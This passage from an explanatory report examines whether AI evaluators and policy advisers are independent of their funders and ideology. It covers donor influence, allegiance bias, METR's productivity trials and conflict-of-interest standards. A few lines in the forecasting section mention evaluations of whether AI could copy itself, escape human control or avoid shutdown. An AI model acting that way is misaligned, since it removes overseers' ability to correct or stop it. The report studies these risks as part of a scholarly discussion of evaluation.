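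Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has specific policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that attention to catastrophic risks would distract legislators from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Raji's objection is about which issues legislators focus on, so it could be right even if every fellow gave honest advice.

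Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This suggests that the programme selected fellows partly for their interest in these risks but didn't require them to hold particular beliefs.

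The senators' offices said that senators make the decisions and senior staff supervise the fellows. That is probably true, but a senator with little time may rely heavily on whoever understands the subject and writes the first draft. Without Horizon, some offices might have had to get that expertise from industry lobbyists. Zwetsloot would prefer the government to hire permanent specialists, which would remove the donor from the arrangement.

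People worried about catastrophic risk are not the only outside funders of government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Schmidt also had large investments in AI companies.

Officials with ties to a donor-funded think tank aren't always paid by the donor. When Ben Buchanan left Georgetown's CSET to help write the Biden administration's AI policies, the university kept paying him, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He still came from a centre that Open Philanthropy almost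 entirely funded, but the donor had much less leverage over him than if it had paid his salary.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 the question of who funds AI advocates reached the courts. OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing, suspected that he or other competitors were backing some of its critics. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, a group with three full-time staff that had supported some of Musk's arguments in court and was campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies.

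OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the list of what the company had demanded from Encode. Mowshowitz reproduces it with hostile commentary in *OpenAI #15*. Several requests concerned Musk, but OpenAI also asked for the name of every Encode donor, with amounts and dates, and all documents about SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said Musk had never funded the group and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another critic, said OpenAI had made similar demands of his group even though the group had no part in the case.

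Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine, that asking for "all" documents is a standard opening position, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He also said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that its support for Musk raised fair questions.

OpenAI was right that readers should know who funds an advocacy group, especially if a competitor might be paying, but this justifies only some of its requests. It could have asked whether Musk, Meta or another competitor had given money without demanding every document about SB 53. A three-person group would find that demand costly even if it had nothing to hide, so refusing it is weak evidence of a hidden backer.

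Who gets to see a group's donor list also matters. If Encode published its list, everyone could use it to judge the group's work. If it gave the list only to OpenAI, the company would learn whom to lobby or avoid, but officials and the public still wouldn't know who funds Encode. Donors who feared retaliation might stop giving, and losing their money could silence a group as effectively as a donor's threat.

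### New America and Google

Barry Lynn's dismissal in 2017 is the best-documented case of possible donor pressure on a technology think tank. Lynn ran Open Markets, a team at New America that studied monopolies. Google, Eric Schmidt and his family foundation had given New America about $21 million over the years. Schmidt, by then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had chaired New America's board.

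The dispute began a year earlier, when Lynn organised a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, complained that Google had received too little notice. In an email quoted by The Intercept (2017), she told Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others", and said that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. Lynn replied that his team didn't normally warn companies about its events.

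In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement praising the decision. The statement disappeared from New America's website for a time. A couple of days later, Slaughter told Lynn that his team had to leave, and New America dismissed him in August.

Lynn said Slaughter forced him out because Schmidt had complained to her. In *New America's Response to the New York Times* (2017), Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for his removal "absolutely false" and blamed his refusal to follow standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". Jonathan Soros, co-chair of New America's board, said neither Google nor Schmidt had threatened funding or asked for changes to the research, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*. Google said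 its funding did not interfere with any think tank's independence or personnel decisions.

There are good reasons to doubt that Google simply ordered the dismissal. Lynn had worked at New America for about 15 years while Google was funding it. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) reports that a consultant hired by the board afterwards interviewed nearly forty people and found that most staff didn't think funders had caused Lynn's departure. But the board had an interest in that finding, and some employees also told the consultant that New America stifled its internal critics.

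Money could have contributed to Lynn's dismissal even if Slaughter was honest about her reasons and Google never asked for it. One of her main complaints was that Lynn gave colleagues too little warning of work that affected them, and one way it affected them was by putting their funding at risk. The same lack of notice would have mattered much less if Open Markets had criticised a company that gave New America nothing.

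The removal of the statement is similar. According to WIRED, Slaughter denied that Schmidt had contacted her before it came down, but did not explain the removal. If she was right, New America may have acted to avoid upsetting a donor who had not yet complained. That would be self-censorship, which an investigator would miss by looking only for threats from the donor.

Other incidents raised the same worry among staff. After the dismissal, Slaughter told them that "basic courtesy" required giving funders a "heads-up" about bad news. Franklin Foer, a fellow whose book criticised the big technology companies, said New America had distanced itself from the book for fear of Google's reaction, then promoted it once the scandal broke. New America disputed his account and pointed out that it had funded the book. Cohen also describes internal forecasts that New America's net assets would fall by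 $11 million in 2017, which would have made it riskier to offend any large donor.

The evidence supports the claim that concern about Google's money affected how New America treated Lynn's team. It doesn't establish that Google demanded Lynn's dismissal, or that Slaughter would have kept him if Google had not been a donor.

### What transparency ratings can measure

After the scandal, New America began publishing how much each donor gave and for what purpose, and transparency watchdogs raised its scores. But it chose not to adopt an official policy on whether staff should warn donors about critical work, so the higher scores reflected better disclosure rather than a solution to the problem Lynn's dismissal had exposed.

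Transparify, the best-known of these raters, awarded up to five stars for how fully a think tank disclosed its donors and the sums they gave. A group that let a donor rewrite its reports could still have earned five stars by fully disclosing its funding, and a group with no corporate money could have earned none if it published nothing about its funding. The ratings are still useful because readers need to know who the donors are to look for signs of their influence.

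Funding trackers add up donations to many groups, but they count only the types of donor they cover. The Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker, for example, covers money from foreign governments, the US government and defence contractors, so it would leave out a grant from a foundation whose donors own shares in an AI company. A tracker for AI policy would need to include developers, their employees and investors, and grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving that pass on other people's money.

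### Telling selection from influence

No published study appears to compare the advice of AI policy organizations by funder. A simple comparison would be misleading. If groups funded by Coefficient Giving favour stricter rules than other groups do, that may be because Coefficient Giving chose groups that already favoured them.

A better study would score each group's published positions before and after it applied for a grant, and compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. In symbols,

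$$\text{influence} = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}),$$

where $F$ is the average score of funded groups and $U$ is the average score of unfunded ones. Suppose that researchers rate support for licensing from 0 to 10 and find the following:

| Groups | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Unfunded | 3.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 |

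In an invented example, funded groups score 3 points higher than unfunded ones after the grants, but they already scored 2.7 points higher before. The money could therefore account for at most 0.3 points of the gap. The other nine-tenths comes from which groups the funders chose.

The comparison would be most convincing among applicants that narrowly won or missed funding, because they should be similar in other ways. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting "many proposals, even good ones", so it probably has the necessary records. It could share them confidentially with researchers who take none of its money.

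Even this study would miss groups that changed their views before applying because they knew what the donor liked, and reports that groups chose not to write. To find these cases, researchers could survey staff anonymously about which projects they had dropped and why. They could also compare how often groups criticise their own donors with how often they criticise similar companies that give them nothing. Grant agreements and donors' comments on drafts would help identify direct editing.

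Another test would be how a group behaves after suddenly losing its main donor. If it kept the same positions, the money was probably not the reason it held them. If it began to criticise the donor's investments within a few months, self-censorship would be a much more likely explanation for its earlier silence.

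## Does a shared ideology make evaluators and advisers less independent?

Advisers whom a donor picked for their views may be sincere and might give the same advice without the money. Critics therefore object to the beliefs of AI evaluators and policy organizations as well as their funding, but they disagree about which way those beliefs distort the results.

### What the critics allege

Much of the criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many members came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity and went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

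Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators, donors and developers now form one network with roots in this movement. One example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent testing. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, did research at Georgetown's CSET, ran the AI programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman objects to the structure rather than to anyone's intentions, and doubts that the public could reasonably trust it.

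Some of the ties are very close. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That makes the conflict less serious, but it doesn't establish when he and OpenAI began discussing the seat. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the whole effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies.

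Other critics think the movement's beliefs lead it to exaggerate. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, jokingly imagines a world that spends little on aviation engineers to study drones hitting passenger jets. It instead funds drone bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people, which the bloggers all think is likely. The serious point is that a field that recruits people because they fear a catastrophe will probably keep finding it plausible, and may neglect more ordinary dangers.

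Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), an article in the student paper the Stanford Review, alleges that effective altruists planned an effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrays AI safety experts as a partisan class that only claims to be neutral. Bass (2026), in a post on X, argues that as Anthropic's value rises, donors who hold its shares can fund more warnings about AI, whatever the evidence. That could explain why the warnings become more prominent, but it doesn't show whether they are true. If the warnings led to rules that reduced Anthropic's value, these donors would also have less money to fund them.

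Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence make almost the opposite charge, that evaluators share their fear of extinction but end up serving the developers. They argue that developers should have to prove their work is safe before continuing, but that evaluators let them continue until someone proves a particular model is dangerous. They also argue that evaluators lend developers credibility, and that officials may take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent. Defenders of evaluators reply that legislators can more easily require testing once someone has worked out how to do it.

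Critics accuse market-minded and pro-industry groups of being inclined to play down risk. Someone who believes that regulation usually does more harm than good may demand proof of danger before supporting a rule, yet accept a mere forecast of the harm the rule would do. According to Forlini, the Trump administration fears that regulation would let China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. An adviser who shares those fears has a reason to hope that AI is safe. Forlini also thinks opponents of regulation attack effective altruism partly to discredit worry about AI in general.

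METR's opposing critics could both be partly right, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI as a whole while being too lenient with a particular developer. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't show that an evaluator is neutral.

### Neglected work, prior views and network ties

Evaluators' defenders point out that conviction draws people to neglected work. Few people would have spent their careers testing whether AI could escape human control unless they thought it might. This explains well why so many evaluators hold similar views, and it is no reason to think they are dishonest. But it is a less convincing reason to keep hiring people who share those views, now that the field has enough money to recruit undecided people.

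Another reply is that every expert has prior views. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism, METR's founder Beth Barnes argued that even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation is too high to accept for the sake of getting AI's benefits sooner. Because she has stated this view publicly, officials can allow for it. Someone who had studied AI for ten years and claimed to have no opinion about its dangers would be harder to assess, and probably no more impartial.

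AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, so some ties are hard to avoid. Defenders are also right that a tie isn't evidence that a result is false. For example, Foundation for Freedom Online criticises METR's chief executive for supporting open borders, but a view on immigration has no obvious bearing on how long a task an AI model can complete. To show bias, a critic would need to find something wrong with the work, such as a test that METR dropped because the result was reassuring.

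However, the network argument still matters when several evaluators agree. People who learned from the same colleagues and worry about the same scenarios are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ evaluators estimate a risk, their errors are equally large on average, and every pair's errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average from a smaller number of fully independent evaluators:

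$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Twelve evaluators whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent evaluators. At a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 5.7. Nobody knows the true correlation among the Forum's twelve members, but even a moderate one would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it appears. This is true even if every member is honest, and it applies equally to a dozen free-market think tanks that agree.

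### What psychotherapy trials show about belief

Researchers have studied the effect of belief most thoroughly in psychotherapy trials, where they call a researcher's preference for a particular therapy "allegiance". These trials are a useful comparison because, as in much AI evaluation, the people running them often hope for a particular result and make many choices along the way.

Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a 1999 study in which researcher allegiance explained 69% of the variation in outcomes. Later estimates are much smaller. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and results. At that correlation, allegiance explains about 7% of the variation, which is still enough to matter when two therapies are about equally effective.

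*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared trials with and without a researcher who had an allegiance to the therapy, such as one who had developed it. Across 240 trials, the odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as high when a researcher had an allegiance (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Suppose 30% of patients recover without therapy, and neutral researchers find that therapy doubles the odds of recovery. They would report that 46% of treated patients recovered, while researchers with an allegiance would report about 53%.

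The effect was reversed in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses that Dragioti and colleagues used, and they found no significant effect for cognitive behavioural therapy. They also found no sign of it in trials where someone had checked that therapists delivered the treatment as intended. The ratio was 0.99 in those trials and 1.54 in the others, but both figures are too imprecise to establish a real difference.

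The cause of the association is also hard to establish. Researchers may prefer a therapy because it works better, in which case their results would favour it without any bias. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation by looking only at trauma therapies that seemed equally effective. If allegiance only reflected which therapy was better, it should have explained none of the variation, but it explained 12%. This is good evidence of bias if the therapies really were equally effective.

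Zimmerman, in *ALLEGIANCE ASSOCIATION OR BIAS?*, compared matched psychotherapy studies and found apparent bias in five of the seven best-matched pairs. Real differences between therapies seemed to better explain a minority of the results. Seven pairs are too few to establish whether bias explains the association between researchers' allegiance and outcomes, and Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, still describe that association as robust but its cause as unclear.

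The blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) points out that, in the 2013 review by Munder and colleagues, researchers who believed in allegiance effects were more likely to find them. A critic convinced that ideology distorts AI evaluation should expect to have the same problem.

These studies make it plausible that belief affects AI evaluations even when no money is involved, but they don't show how much. They also suggest that careful methods reduce the effect. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), which covered 79 comparisons of therapies, found a stronger association between researchers' allegiance and their results where the methods were weaker. An official should therefore worry less about an evaluator's beliefs when the result came from a fixed test, and more when the evaluator had to interpret interviews or guess the chance of a catastrophe.

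### Opposed experts who failed to converge

If ideology came mostly from not having heard the other side's arguments, a long discussion should reduce disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, and the experiment was later published as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and eleven skeptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events.

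Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the two groups barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the fall was not all due to the discussion.

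The two groups were closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. They disagreed more about speed. The skeptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

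Failure to converge doesn't show that either side was biased. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{strength of the evidence},$$

where the strength is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a test result is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. Someone who starts at 20% should move to 71%, and someone who starts at 0.12% should move only to 1.2%. Both have treated the evidence identically. An evaluator with strong prior views can therefore still be useful if it reports how strong the evidence is, and lets readers apply it to their own starting point.

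One of the most informative questions for both the skeptics and the worried group was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments hardly shifted the skeptics' views, but they said a real demonstration would. The worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Even so, the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 1.2 points. It would probably narrow the gap less if the skeptics saw METR as part of the opposing camp.

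The experiment came from the network that Bak-Coleman describes. Open Philanthropy paid for it and helped recruit the worried participants, and Page Hedley helped with the data analysis. Yet the institute reported that the skeptics worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the worried group, and met their deadlines more often. A campaign to spread alarm would have been unlikely to volunteer details that reflect well on the skeptics.

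### METR's programmer trial

METR's best-known finding against expectation came from a 2025 trial of AI programming tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. After a programmer had described a task, the researchers randomly decided whether he or she could use AI for it. Nearly everyone's estimate of the effect was wrong:

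| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The result surprised Becker and colleagues too, according to Fortune. They looked for flaws in the experiment and found none that seemed likely to account for most of the slowdown. They also warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or to later models.

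METR's finding that AI tools slowed experts down counts against the charge of alarmism, because people who worry about AI speeding up its own development would expect the tools to make experts much faster. It also counts against the charge that METR serves AI developers, who sell these tools and would hardly want to advertise that result.

The results of METR's follow-up experiment were much less clear. METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. But many programmers were now unwilling to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR thought the true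 gain was larger than it had measured and called its figures "only very weak evidence" of the size of that gain.

METR published a slowdown as it stood, then explained why a later speedup of 18% was probably too small. That difference might make a reader suspicious, but the explanation is convincing because participants themselves described avoiding tasks that would probably have shown a larger speedup. METR also didn't present the 18% figure as a discovery. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) complained that other people did.

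In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, and METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff had learned from the 2025 trial not to overestimate AI, but admits they may have relied on that trial too heavily. If so, loyalty to an earlier finding made them underestimate AI, the opposite of what their critics would predict.

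Findings like these are modest evidence that METR is impartial. Suppose an impartial evaluator would publish an unwelcome result 90% of the time, and a biased evaluator would do so 60% of the time. Someone who began with even odds that METR was impartial should then raise the probability only to 60% after seeing one unwelcome result published. A single trial also provides little evidence about METR's work on other subjects, where it may have stronger expectations or more room for judgment.

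Both sides can also pick examples that suit them. A defender can cite the 2025 slowdown, and a critic can cite METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. A fairer test would cover every study METR started, including any it abandoned, and what its staff predicted beforehand. If most of the abandoned studies had been heading towards reassuring results, the charge of alarmism would look much stronger.

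METR could also let someone who expects the opposite result help design a study. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes how some psychotherapy researchers already do this, by having each therapy's supporters plan and supervise the treatment on their side. In a study of whether AI is speeding up AI research, METR could let a skeptic choose half the measures before anyone sees the data.

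## How much do disclosure rules and conflict-of-interest policies catch?

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, the main attempt at a common rule for AI evaluators, on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* web page. Kalkar and colleagues' citation of AEF-1 lists Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, first, and also includes Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio.

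Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which helped draft AEF-1, are also the early adopters that the Forum links to. A standard is likely to suit the organizations that wrote it, so meeting AEF-1 is weaker evidence of independence for these three than for an evaluator that had no part in drafting it. Still, professions often write their own standards, and evaluators know better than most what puts pressure on them.

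### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Its main requirements are:

- Control. Section 2.2 reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is normally the developer.
- A conflict policy. Requirement 2.3 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest.
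- Disclosure. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. More specific items cover matters such as shareholdings and whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.
- Access and resources. Evaluators need to be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
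- Autonomy. The evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- Transparency about methods.

The description of access, resources and autonomy comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which builds on AEF-1.

Some of these requirements are easier to meet than others. A developer could supply a third of an evaluator's income and be able to end its access at any time without "controlling" it in the usual sense. An evaluator could also publish a weak conflict policy and follow it faithfully. The requirements on access and autonomy are harder to meet because the developer must agree to them.

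METR's summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 fits the autonomy requirement awkwardly, since Anthropic could edit the text. METR disclosed this in a "note on independence" at the top, which also said the work was unpaid. The note was honest but covered only what Anthropic was allowed to do. One more sentence is enough to describe what effect a company's comments had, which is much more useful to readers. Jurkovic and colleagues did this in their October review, reporting that Anthropic's comments had led METR to make small wording changes and improve part of its method, but had not changed any conclusion.

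A developer can also gain influence through security measures that look ordinary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists company-managed devices and activity logs among the possible safeguards for sensitive data, but warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. An evaluator who drafts criticism on a developer-managed laptop may have to assume that the developer can read it. A checklist answer about who employs the evaluator would not reveal this influence.

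### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members in November 2026, some people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. On 3 December he published a list of what he considers its loopholes, which opens with a hypothetical family. Andy and his sister start an AI company, and their father considers investing. Andy then gives his sister his shares and starts an evaluator, which his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

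The general duty in section 2.4 covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. A job offer from the company under review is plainly relevant, so Andy would break the standard if he kept quiet. But he would decide what counted as relevant, and he could answer every specific question on the checklist truthfully without mentioning the offer. Many people who would never lie in reply to a direct question will leave out something nobody asked about. Bak-Coleman's objections are best read as a list of missing questions, some of which are easier to add than others.

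AEF-1's staff question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for a developer, so it misses former consultants and someone who left OpenAI last month. AEF-1 could adopt the 48-month period that *PNAS* uses by changing a few words.

The checklist has no question about job offers either. METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic anyway, but a less conscientious evaluator could leave such talks undisclosed.

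**Control by a competitor.** Section 2.2 prohibits control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't mention its rivals. In principle, OpenAI could own an evaluator outright and send it to assess Anthropic. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding, so readers would know about it. Disclosure may be enough for a small stake, such as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, but it isn't enough for outright control, because the rival could choose the evaluator's managers and set its priorities.

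**Family and friends.** AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse or dependant, but its checklist has no specific question that would reveal a sister's shares or a close friendship. METR's statement about its staff's social ties, which Gyges quotes, is too general to be much use. A reader of METR's report on Anthropic needs to know whether anyone who worked on the report is close to someone at Anthropic, and that person's role in it. METR could disclose this without naming the friend.

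Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The same is true of disclosure rules in general. Nearly every evaluator that relies on invitations has this hope, so disclosing it wouldn't help a reader tell them apart. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of twelve African evaluation projects, also supports the concern. It found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access they relied on never had more than partial independence.

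The same study treats free credits from a technology provider as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them, and a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts. By that measure, a contract guaranteeing METR two years of access would increase its independence more than any statement about its worries. AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition and still lose access a month later.

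An evaluator can disclose who funds it without disclosing that a funder owns shares in the developer being evaluated. This gap is harder to close than the others because the evaluator may not know what its donors own, and a private investor may not want to say. A workable rule would apply only to large donors. For example, an evaluator could ask anyone who provides more than a tenth of its income whether AI companies make up a substantial part of their wealth, and publish the answer or the refusal.

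Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) takes about one. He says that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI and that about a third cite the authors' own work. The objection to length is weak, because much of AEF-1 covers access and methods, which the medical policy doesn't need to cover in the same way. His point about the narrow range of sources is stronger, since medical journals had been asking about recent employment for years and the drafters could have borrowed the question.

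### Evaluators' own policies

METR's conflict-of-interest policy uses a thought experiment instead of a list. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether publishing all of this would give a reasonable person outside METR "materially less trust in the assessment", as quoted by Bak-Coleman.

This test can cover ties that no checklist anticipates, such as talks about a job, an old feud or a shared house. It also makes METR's staff consider how the conflict would look to an outsider, but its weakness is that they have to imagine the outsider's view. They know and like the colleague in question, and research on auditors suggests that people inside a conflict tend to underestimate it. METR could fix this with little effort by showing an anonymised account to, say, five people with no connection to AI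 safety and asking how the conflict looks to them.

METR says that it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses in its reports any that remain unmitigated. Read literally, this policy lets METR leave out any conflict it believes it has dealt with. It would be better to disclose both the conflict and what METR did about it, so that readers can judge whether the remedy was good enough.

Transluce relies more on fixed rules. Its staff, board members and some contractors must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to provide public accountability. At a minimum, Transluce recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant also count. Other conflicts may lead to recusal or closer supervision of the person's work.

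Transluce's rule settles the clearest cases without anyone having to imagine a reasonable person, but its wording leaves three openings:

- The automatic recusal applies to people who carry out an evaluation, whereas the duty to report also applies to those who oversee one. A manager with shares in OpenAI would have to report them, but the minimum rule wouldn't stop the manager from supervising a study of OpenAI.
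- It covers only the developer under evaluation. Someone with a large stake in Anthropic could work on a report about OpenAI, its closest rival.
- "Significant" has no figure attached. American rules for medical researchers with federal health grants set a threshold of $5,000 for shares in listed companies, and count any shareholding at all in a private one.

Transluce may handle all three sensibly, since its policy allows it to do more than the minimum, but readers can't rely on precautions that the policy doesn't require.

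Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization generally asks clients to pay a fair market price for its work. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as miscellaneous grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses staff who have a financial interest in the organization under evaluation.

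METR refuses developers' fees but accepts their free tokens for general research, while Apollo accepts fees but refuses side grants. Both positions are defensible. A fee for a defined piece of work is easy to see and price, whereas a general subsidy can grow without anyone deciding that it should. But a client can decline to pay a fee again. Apollo's norms predate its move into selling monitoring software. They cover grants and investments from developers but don't mention sales to developers, which could become the larger financial tie.

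### The open letter on embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter dated 18 September 2026, is stricter than AEF-1 in several ways. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the Algorithmic Justice League founder Joy Buolamwini. Narayanan and Buolamwini are not in the camp that worries mainly about extinction, so support for the letter extends beyond the network that Bak-Coleman describes. Many of the other signatories run evaluators that would gain work if developers adopted its conditions.

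The letter has five conditions. Embedded evaluators should be meaningfully independent and control their own text. Developers should admit several organizations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be safe from retaliation, and their funding should be secure even after an unflattering report. Finally, they should have the same access as the developer's highly privileged staff, including candid one-to-one conversations.

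The letter says that evaluation organizations should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers rivals of the company under review as well as the company itself. The Forum could close the gap that Bak-Coleman found in section 2.2 of AEF-1 by adding those words there. The letter also excludes evaluators that do other significant business with these companies.

Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture might pass the financial part of Anthropic's independence test, but it fails the letter's test because it is one of Anthropic's main sales partners. The letter's test is better for judging big firms, which can be very keen to protect a business relationship they could survive without.

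The arrangements that followed only partly met the letter's conditions. OpenAI admitted several organizations, but it gave Apollo a list of approved staff rather than candid access to everyone relevant. The letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, if the redaction process has a time limit. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's November assessment probably fits that list, but outsiders can't see whether Anthropic applied it narrowly enough for the redactions themselves to fit.

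### What medicine does differently

Medical journals have had longer than the AI field to work out what authors should disclose. On the ICMJE's disclosure form, authors report grants, consulting fees, shares, patents, travel and other ties from the past 36 months, and any support for the work itself, with no time limit. The ICMJE also recognises that personal relationships, rivalries and intellectual beliefs can create conflicts, and it tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Few evaluators who work inside an AI developer could meet that last standard today.

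The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology bar guideline panel members from voting where they have a relevant company tie. They define relevant ties broadly, including ties to companies whose drugs or devices compete with those the guideline covers. They have also long required the chair and most of the panel to be free of such ties. This protects the panel's discussions and drafts as well as its votes, because the chair decides what the panel discusses and who writes the first draft.

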